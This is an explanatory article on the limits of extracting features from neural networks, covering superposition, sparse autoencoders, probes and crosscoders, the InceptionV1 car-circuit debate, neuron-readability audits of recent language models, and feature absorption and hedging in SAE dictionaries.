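# Limits of feature extraction in neural networks: distributed, compositional and context-dependent representations

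## How features are extracted from a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. An automatic training procedure uses examples to adjust the weights a little at a time until the network does a task well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Engineers can inspect every weight and follow every step of the arithmetic, but they cannot tell from this what the network has learned. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. One common approach is to record the numbers a network computes while it processes an input and break them into features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network itself represents. If this worked completely, a researcher could tell that a network had detected an insult or a bug in a piece of code, even if its output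 gave no sign of it.

Feature extraction works in part, and much of the difficulty comes from how networks store information. Information can be distributed, meaning that many units carry it jointly, just as a screen has no yellow lamp and shows yellow by lighting its red and green lamps together. It can be compositional, meaning that the arrangement of the parts matters as well as the parts themselves. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but describe different events. Information can also be context-dependent, meaning that the same sign has different meanings in different surroundings. A nod means yes in London but often no in Sofia, so a visitor who learned to read nods in London will often misread them in Sofia.

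### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. The basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function to produce a single number. In the networks discussed here, this function is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers that a network computes at a given point for a given input are its activations. The activations of one layer form a vector, which is a list of numbers or, equivalently, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Most of what follows concerns the geometry of that space.

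Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Every layer then does two things. An attention module moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons, works on each token separately. Neither of them replaces the token's vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that after layer L the vector is a plain sum:

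h = starting vector + everything the attention modules added + everything the MLPs added, up to layer L

This running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that all layers read from and write to, and that does no processing itself. The stream has some hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a fifty-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one.

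The residual stream also has no natural axes. If the whole space were rotated, and the weights that touch it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything. Neurons inside an MLP, by contrast, are real units of the computation because the ReLU acts on each one separately, which makes them an obvious place to look for concepts. However, neurons in language models are usually polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) reports one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, requests to web servers and Korean text.

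### Concepts as directions

The usual alternative to treating single neurons as features is to use directions in activation space, which are fixed mixtures of many neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction, and the strength of the concept on a given input is the length of the activation along that direction. To calculate this length, one scales the direction to length 1, multiplies each of its entries by the matching entry of the activation, and adds up the products. The best-known early evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

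Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), acknowledged that his team's earlier definition of the linear representation hypothesis had conflated two claims. The first is that every feature is a single line in activation space. The second is that features are mathematically linear, meaning that two features present together appear as the sum of their vectors and a stronger feature appears as a longer vector. Olah thought the second claim was far more important, and it leaves some room for features that lie along curves.

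The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis covers all features, while the weak version covers only some. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples to the strong version and argue that hardly anything could refute the weak one. Success with one concept in one model implies little about the next concept or the next model. They counted 447 new papers using the hypothesis's name in 2025, up from two in 2022, and found that a large share of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify its tools but never tests it. One of those tools is the sparse autoencoder, described below.

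### Superposition, with three concepts in two dimensions

Two features do not interfere with each other if their directions are perpendicular. But a space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks fit more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular to each other.

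Suppose, for example, that a network has two dimensions and must store three concepts: French, cooking and sarcasm. It represents them as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The projection of any one of these vectors onto another is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. A text that is French and nothing else therefore gives a reading of 1 for French and false readings, called interference, of −0.5 for cooking and sarcasm. Because the interference here is all negative, a ReLU sets it to zero and the network recovers the correct values exactly.

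Now take a French recipe. The activation is the sum of two arrows, and each concept pushes the other's reading down by a half.

| What the text contains | Raw readings (French, cooking, sarcasm) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and cooking | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| French, with a little cooking (0.4) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

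The ReLU removes false positives, but it cannot restore the signal that interference subtracts from concepts that are present. Two concepts at full strength are each read at half strength, and a weak concept is read as zero when a strong one is also present. When all three concepts are present at full strength, the readings are the same as when none is present.

Superposition works better when features are sparse, meaning that each one appears rarely, because such collisions are then less frequent. If each of the three concepts appears independently in one text out of a hundred, only about one in a hundred of the texts that contain any of them will contain more than one. If each appears independently in half of all texts, that share rises to more than half.

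Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training finds such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features x into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a bias. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. Given five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon interfere positively, which a ReLU alone does not remove, so the network also learned a slightly negative bias that removed the small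 false readings. Networks without the ReLU did not use superposition at any level of sparsity.

Storing three features in two dimensions is a modest gain, but the gain grows quickly with size. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons, even if the next layer must be able to read each feature with a simple linear measurement. This proof only shows what is possible. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize" to actual networks, and whether superposition makes real neurons polysemantic is still disputed.

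### The sparse autoencoder

If the picture is right, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. Extracting features means recovering that list and working out which directions are in use on each input. Mathematicians had studied this problem for decades as dictionary learning. Interpretability researchers mostly use a version called the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network that they train on recorded activations from the model under study. An SAE has more units, called latents, than the activation has dimensions, often many times more.

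The SAE takes in one activation vector x. Its first half, the encoder, computes a raw score for every latent: a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a bias. A ReLU then sets all negative scores to zero, and the numbers that survive, z₁ to zₘ, are the strengths of the latents. The second half, the decoder, holds one direction d for each latent, and the full set of these directions is the dictionary. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

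x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together so as to minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error, which measures the gap between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The second is a penalty on latent strength, which pushes most latents to zero on most inputs. The number λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and a shorter description. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more natural, but a count changes in whole steps and gives the training procedure no slope to follow. The SAE could also reduce the penalty without using fewer latents, by making every strength tiny and every dictionary direction very long. To prevent this, researchers usually fix the directions at length 1 or include their length in the penalty.

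The penalty also makes latents read too low. Suppose an activation is exactly a times one dictionary direction, so z should equal a. The loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the latent is too low by λ/2 every time it fires. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, describes designs introduced to avoid this shrinkage. A Top-k SAE removes the penalty, and its encoder keeps only the k highest scores, with k commonly between about 32 and 150. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent learns its own threshold, and scores below it become zero while those above it stay unchanged.

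The encoder is still crude in all of these designs, as the French recipe shows. If an SAE had the three correct directions as its dictionary, strengths of 1, 1 and 0 would rebuild the recipe's activation perfectly. But an encoder that just measures the length along each direction gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the copy is half as long as it should be. Older dictionary-learning methods would get this right because they search for the best strengths for each activation. Bricken and colleagues chose the cruder method deliberately, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a search might be too strong and find features that the language model could never use, since the model's own layers are about as simple as the SAE's encoder.

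Their main SAE split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into 4,096 latents. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. The rest is reconstruction error, and the dictionary gives no information about it. In the largest SAE, roughly 65 per cent of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

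### From latents to labels

A trained latent has a number but no name. To label it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the latent most strongly, and look for what those passages have in common. Increasingly, a second language model does this last step. Latent 31164353 in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly on other bridges and tourist sights. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about a thousand such passages fitted the proposed label, and those with strong activations fitted it very well.

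That procedure establishes that the concept is present when the latent fires, but not that the latent fires when the concept is present. This second property, sensitivity, is harder to measure because someone must first find every instance of the concept in a large and varied collection of texts. Anthropic's researchers have acknowledged that they found the first property much easier to evaluate. Sensitivity matters at least as much for anyone who wants to use a latent as an alarm.

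Many papers, including those of Bricken and Templeton, call the latents "features", but a latent is part of the SAE and may or may not match a feature of the network under study. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train two SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the latents agree. Common and clear latents tend to recur, unlike rare ones. Since both SAEs are trained on the same network, at least some of the difference must come from the method.

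### Probes, steering and transcoders

When researchers already know which concept they want to find, they can train a linear probe instead of learning a dictionary. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one property in the activations. The result can depend on how researchers define that property. Lee and colleagues cite the example of a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to detect "my piece" and "your piece" were 99 per cent accurate. Probes for black and white pieces were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, which had seemed to show that the model had no linear representation of the board.

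A probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations, or removing one, and observing what changes. When Templeton's team amplified the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the model's answers shifted towards the topic of the bridge. However, a direction that controls a behaviour need not be the only place where the model represents it, as Barez and colleagues point out with the example of a model's refusals. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but learns to imitate a computation, taking the input of an MLP and predicting the MLP's output through a sparse layer of latents. It therefore describes a step from one state of the model to the next, rather than the state at one point, as an SAE does.

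### Four assumptions

An SAE produces a dictionary from any set of activations. Whether the dictionary's entries correspond to features depends on four assumptions, and each technical case below tests at least one of them.

1. Features are directions, and a concept keeps the same direction wherever it turns up.
2. Features add. The activation for several concepts at once is the sum of their separate vectors. A sum has no order, so if "dog", "bites" and "man" each contribute a fixed vector, the total is the same whoever does the biting. How networks represent such structure, if they do build everything from sums, is the open question of *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024).
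3. Few features are active at once. Without this, interference swamps the readings, and the penalty in the loss pushes the SAE towards descriptions that are too short.
4. The text used to train the SAE contains the features, and contains them often enough for the SAE to learn them.

The first three fit into one equation, f(x) = Az(x), where A is the dictionary and z(x) is a list of non-negative strengths, at most K of which are above zero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that if the equation holds exactly, any rival description that is also efficient must use at least twice as many features on some input. A description is efficient if neither its dictionary nor its descriptions of inputs could shrink without the other growing. This result would be a strong reason to treat the features as a fact about the network rather than a choice made by the researcher. But the proof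 requires data that covers every combination of features, and real text does not.

The fourth assumption fails even for single features. Olah noted in 2024 that a dictionary with 13 million latents had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred of these. He inferred that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found, most of them so rare that an SAE's training data might never include enough examples for it to learn them.

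## The car detector in InceptionV1: is information spread across neurons?

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network from 2014 that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, about a hundred of them dog breeds. From 2018, a small group of researchers, later based at OpenAI, tried to explain the network one neuron at a time and succeeded for many neurons. They could trace how it builds circle detectors from curve detectors, and dog-head detectors from detectors for eyes, snouts and fur.

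*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in one of InceptionV1's later middle layers that detected cars by responding to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. The researchers expected the next layer to have a car neuron too, but they found that the car signal went into several neurons that seemed to be mainly dog detectors. They called this superposition and explained it as a way of saving neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place in a photograph, so a later layer could still distinguish them from the pattern of activity. They were most struck that the network already had a clean car neuron before it mixed the car signal with others, so the mixing could not be a failure to tell cars from dogs.

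They also described a neuron, 4e:55, that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They considered whether these had something in common and decided that these did not.

### Why researchers stopped reading neurons

Mixed neurons make the connections between neurons very hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. *Zoom In* had described a programme of explaining networks through such connections, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls polysemantic neurons the roadblock to that programme. The idea of superposition also led to a proposed remedy, separating the features with an SAE. When the 2024 paper applied SAEs to InceptionV1, they split some of the mixed neurons into cleaner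 parts.

Two measurements from 2023 suggested that neurons in language models are even harder to interpret. At OpenAI, Cammarata and others had GPT-4 write short explanations of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model, and checked how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activity. The explanations captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent, according to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong. At Anthropic, Bricken's team had a rater score the neurons of their one-layer model out of 14. The median score was 0, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about what the neuron did.

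These figures show that neurons were hard to read, but they do not show superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with French pointing along (0.71, 0.71) and cooking along (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds equally to both, so it looks mixed. But the two directions are perpendicular, so neither feature interferes with the other, and the layer holds no more features than it has neurons. The same post lists this as one of three ways to get mixed neurons without superposition. The others are features that do not lie along straight lines and computations that do not use separate features. The InceptionV1 circuit mattered because it seemed to show superposition taking place.

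### What the car signal was for

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped find the circuit, withdrew the original interpretation of it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the AI company Goodfire. He argues that if the network stores "car" in superposition across its dog neurons, some later neuron must detect that particular combination and recover "car" from it. He found no such neuron, and after six years he knows of no second published circuit with the right structure.

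According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about the essay, Cammarata's team had AI agents trace the circuit and cut its connections one by one. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera. These neurons send their signal to both the circuits that classify cars and those that classify dogs. So later layers do use the "dog" neurons to recognise cars, but for a property that cars and dogs share.

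On this account, the tools caused the mistake. To find out what a neuron detects, researchers often have an algorithm draw the image that excites it most. InceptionV1's training photographs contain far more dogs than cars, and the algorithm tended to settle on images of dogs. Leiphone describes a similar correction for neuron 4e:55. Cammarata's team used a stricter drawing method, which keeps the network's activations for the drawn image close to those for real photographs. They found that the neuron is excited by V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes, flames, the fronts of cars and the jets of a fireboat, and inhibited by round things. This explanation is plausible, although a V shape accounts for faces and bonnets more easily than for the cat legs reported in 2020.

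Cammarata also tried to force superposition to appear. Leiphone reports that he cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Each of the ten neurons was interpretable and covered a broader category than the original neurons did. One neuron for curves and rings, for example, replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. If networks combine unrelated features when they run short of neurons, these ten should have responded to mixtures of unrelated things. But the test is weaker than it looks, because only rare features went into superposition in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, and curves are common in photographs. A layer that had to represent thousands of rarely needed concepts would be a harder test.

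The essay's other evidence from images concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where the researchers had originally found almost no readable neurons. Cammarata blames the network's design, which he thinks made the later layers overflow. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with the improvements that have since become standard, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This may help explain why researchers working on different networks disagree. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons are a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, an image network older than InceptionV1, and that directions mixing many neurons gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand.

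### Ninety per cent of neurons, by what count?

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixed neurons developed through what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron learns to detect one thing early in training, then comes to detect others, each close to something it already detects. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then also came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it detected two unrelated things.

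The growth explains why the two functions share a neuron and makes the neuron easier to describe. But it does not help anyone use the neuron as a detector, because they still have to work out which function made it fire.

The essay's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in this model computes two weighted sums, applies a smooth version of the ReLU to one, and multiplies the result by the other. Its output can therefore be positive or negative, and each sign, or pole, can have its own meaning. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

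This 90 per cent and the 1.7 per cent of 2023 measure different things, so they don't show that neurons have become fifty times more readable. The older figure is the share of neurons for which a short text predicted most of the variation in activity. The new one is the share for which an auditor judged that the things that excite the neuron belong together. That judgement depends on where the auditor draws the line, as Cammarata says. Counting closely related idioms in two languages as separate jobs would lower the share, and so would giving more weight to weak activations. His Titanic neuron, for example, fires weakly for stories of other voyages and for steam engines. He replies that weak activations mostly bring in related things and seldom make a neuron unreadable, and that the tools also sometimes make neurons look less readable than they are. Many of the Titanic neuron's apparently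 unrelated firings turned out to predict that the next word was "boat", which a tool that looked only at the preceding text had missed. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted.

Other researchers were divided about the essay. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but saw no significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata conceded that some readers had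 taken his claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. These comments date from October, and the detailed measurements on language models came out in November, so Potts's complaint about evidence now has less force. Hilton's complaint is mostly about scale, which better labels for single neurons do not address.

### Removing weak activations and testing descriptions

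*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire co-authored by Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP consists of many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In every layer and for every token, the team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 per cent. If the loss started at 2 in natural-logarithm units, the model would give the correct token about 6 per cent less probability on average.

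This result matters for the argument about weak activations. If most weak activations make little difference to what the model does, researchers lose little by describing only the strong ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) had already found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used neurons to trace circuits.

But the 92.2 per cent excludes the model's shared expert, which is active on every token and which the Goodfire team left unchanged. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), another LessWrong post, calculates that the same rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons once the shared expert is included. The post also reports tests on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In all four families of ordinary models, without experts, larger models needed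 a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if every neuron had a perfect label, a full explanation of one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model could involve hundreds of thousands of labels.

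inneratom-ai also suspects that the router makes expert neurons look cleaner than they are. A neuron that only ever receives tokens of one kind will seem selective whatever it does. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router had. The authors have yet to try this on the model that Goodfire used, and they note that its router pays much less attention to what the token is.

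Sparsity doesn't show whether the surviving activations make sense, so Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons made each neuron fire and which later ones used its output. They then grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One exception was a neuron for Colorado that had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

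They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and they tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model read the description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was 95 per cent accurate at telling such passages from random text.
- A model used the description to guess the neuron's activity token by token, in the range where the neuron fires strongly. The team then removed the neuron and put the guesses in its place. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could possibly repair.
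- A model wrote new text designed to excite the neuron. This text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The accuracy test is the easiest of the three. Random text rarely has anything to do with Colorado, for example, so a vague description would often pass. A test against passages about Utah would be harder. The replacement test is much harder to pass with a vague description, because the guesses have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use.

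The results might also differ on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, an anonymous critic, testingthewaters (2026), argues that people want interpretability mainly for situations that nobody foresaw, so success on familiar documents does not yet show that a method is useful. The critic would like to see tests on gibberish, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to break a model's safety training. The specially written passages of Tigges and colleagues address this slightly because they are new text, but they were written to fit the descriptions. Average loss has a similar weakness, since removing a weak activation that matters in only one document in a million will hardly change the average.

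### One job per neuron, many neurons per fact

The argument about whether neurons are "clean" can easily conflate the claim that each neuron has a single job with the claim that each concept has a single neuron. The evidence so far in favour of neurons supports only the first claim. Every neuron in a network could have a single job even if none of the concepts we wanted to find had its own neuron.

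Suppose that eight neurons help a model recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, each adding 1 to the model's score for "Paris". One detects French landmarks, another capital cities, a third iron structures, and so on. Each neuron detects one clear feature, but no single neuron encodes the fact. If "Paris" beats "Rome" by 4 overall, removing any one of these neurons leaves "Paris" ahead by 3, and an investigator would have to remove five before the model answered "Rome".

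Language models seem to store many facts in roughly this way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off to see what would make a model get a fact wrong. They usually had to change many neurons. But these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could read their labels to see how the model reached its answer.

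This is quite different from the 2020 picture of the car circuit, although in both cases the information is spread across neurons. If "car" were stored across a group of dog neurons, their labels would give no hint of it, and only the exact combination would reveal it. In the Eiffel Tower example, the labels do hint at the answer. Deleting the fact still requires changing many neurons, and finding one neuron inactive doesn't show that the model lacks it.

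Shone and Dunlap also looked at single jobs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which tries neurons out in safety work. Most earlier work asked what makes a neuron fire, but they focused on its output. They explain that a neuron can affect the residual stream only by adding a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so its output can mean the same thing every time even when its inputs vary widely. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one job when judged by its output, even though its inputs are a strange mixture and an automatic description of them does not mention John.

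A fixed vector could still contain two unrelated concepts, just as a neuron in the old account could carry information about both dogs and cars. To check, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates how small changes at an intermediate layer affect the model's later output, averages these estimates over many positions in text, and uses the result to translate a vector into the words it makes more likely. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure depends on the lens's accuracy, and Anthropic reported in October 2026 that very noisy estimates at some positions corrupt the average. Because the lens's output is limited to words, it may also miss concepts that have no convenient word.

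### From one layer to the next

Information can also be spread over layers. In the simplest case, one layer adds a vector to the residual stream, and the vector stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. SAEs trained separately on layers 10, 11 and 12 may therefore find the same feature three times, and the method does not link the three latents. The case is harder when several layers each contribute only part of a feature.

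Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to deal with both cases. It is a kind of SAE that reads several layers at once. For each latent it computes one strength z from all the layers together, but it learns a separate direction d for each layer, and it rebuilds the activation at layer l as

x̂ˡ = bˡ + z₁d₁ˡ + z₂d₂ˡ + … + zₘdₘˡ

Training adds up the reconstruction errors of all the layers and penalises each latent by its strength times the total length of its directions. One latent, rather than ten, can then represent a feature that persists through ten layers. Each latent has a separate direction for each layer because the network may represent a concept differently from layer to layer, as several earlier studies had reported. If every concept changed in this way, a label for a neuron in layer 10 would be of little use in layer 20.

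The vectors that neurons add seem to change little between layers. Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. A researcher can therefore often compare or add up the contributions of neurons from different layers without working out a new translation for each layer. Whole activations may still change form, since attention modules also add to the residual stream and later neurons can cancel what earlier ones added. The neurons that contribute to a fact may also still be in different layers.

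## First letters of words: detectors with unexplained exceptions

An inactive neuron does not show that a model lacks a concept, but an inactive SAE latent should be better evidence, because SAEs are meant to gather each concept into one latent. The first letter of a word is a good test because anyone can check it by looking at the word.

### A latent for words beginning with S

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for it. The SAEs they used had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Their prompts listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activations at the new word, trained a linear probe for each letter, and looked for the latent that best matched each probe. For most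 letters, one or two latents clearly stood out.

In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often a detector is right when it fires with the share of cases it finds, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the probe could identify the S from the activation. Latent 1085, which fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar variants, was active instead.

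Chanin and colleagues tested whether latent 1085 carried the information that the word starts with S. They switched off one latent at a time and measured the difference between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. Switching off latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. When they removed only the part of latent 1085's direction that lay along the S probe, the rest had no significant effect on the answer. The information about the first letter was therefore in the latent for the word, which they called "feature absorption".

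Their absorption rate is the share of words for which all of the following hold, out of the words whose letter the probe gets right:

- every latent that normally detects the letter is silent;
- switching off some other latent hurts the model's answer by at least 1.0 more than switching off any other;
- that latent's direction points at least slightly along the probe's.

This count is conservative because it excludes cases where two latents share the absorbed letter or where the letter latent fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that the model has already moved the information about the letter to the position where it outputs its answer.

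The team found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained themselves on small Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer active at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* and measured a rate of 0.49 in a widely used type of SAE with about 65,000 latents, 40 of them active per token on average. At that rate, the letter latents miss nearly half of the words.

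### Why an exception costs less

Suppose the direction s represents "starts with S", the direction w represents "the word *short*", and the two are perpendicular and each have length 1. The activation for "short" is then s + w. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction reconstructs this activation with both latents active at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2.

The SAE can instead give the "short" latent the direction s + w, so that this latent supplies the S as well. The S latent's encoder then subtracts w, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 on "short" and still gives 1 on every other S-word. The copy of the activation is still perfect, but the penalty falls to 1.

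Training can reach this solution gradually, because each small step towards full absorption lowers the loss. If the "short" latent takes over a fraction δ of the S, the S latent fires at 1 − δ and the total strength falls to 2 − δ. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the merged direction can be longer than 1. If all directions have length 1, the merged latent has to fire at √2, or about 1.41, to supply both parts, which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption.

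To see what happens as the dictionary grows, suppose a text contains 100 words starting with S, including ten occurrences of "short" and five each of "stone" and "snake".

| Latents in the dictionary | Active latents if S always fires | Active latents with exceptions | S-words on which S is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| S only | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| S, "short" | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| S, "short", "stone", "snake" | 120 | 100 | 20 |
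| S and every S-word | 200 | 100 | 100 |

In the smallest dictionary, the first-letter latent fires on every S-word, but no latent distinguishes one S-word from another. Adding a latent for a specific word reduces the reconstruction error, and the SAE can then lower its sparsity penalty by not firing the first-letter latent on that word. Bussmann's team found the same pattern in a tiny model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl", "Lily", "Sue" and other female words. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

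The argument depends on a hierarchy in which the specific feature never appears without the general one. Chanin and colleagues relaxed this condition in artificial data, letting the specific feature appear alone 5 per cent of the time. The general latent then fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present, a milder fault they called partial absorption. They also found absorption in Top-k SAEs, where leaving one latent inactive on "short" frees a place for another.

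### Dictionaries that are too large or too small

In the last row of the table, the S latent never fires, and many latents for individual words together detect the words that start with S. This is an extreme case of splitting, in which one concept becomes several latents as the dictionary grows. Milder cases do little harm. One Gemma Scope SAE had a latent for capital L and another for lowercase l, and a researcher who wants all L-words can use both. With absorption, one latent appears to detect all the words starting with a letter, so the researcher has no reason to look for others.

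A smaller dictionary would have fewer exceptions, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different fault that gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. Suppose an SAE has a single latent for four S-words, one of which is "short", and the latent fires at strength 1 on all four. If its direction is exactly s, it reconstructs the other three words perfectly but misses the w component of "short", for a total squared error of 1. If its direction is s + ¼w, it introduces a small error on the other three words but reduces the error on "short", for a total of 3 × (¼)² + (¾)² = 0.75. Mixing some of "short" into the S latent therefore lowers the SAE's total error.

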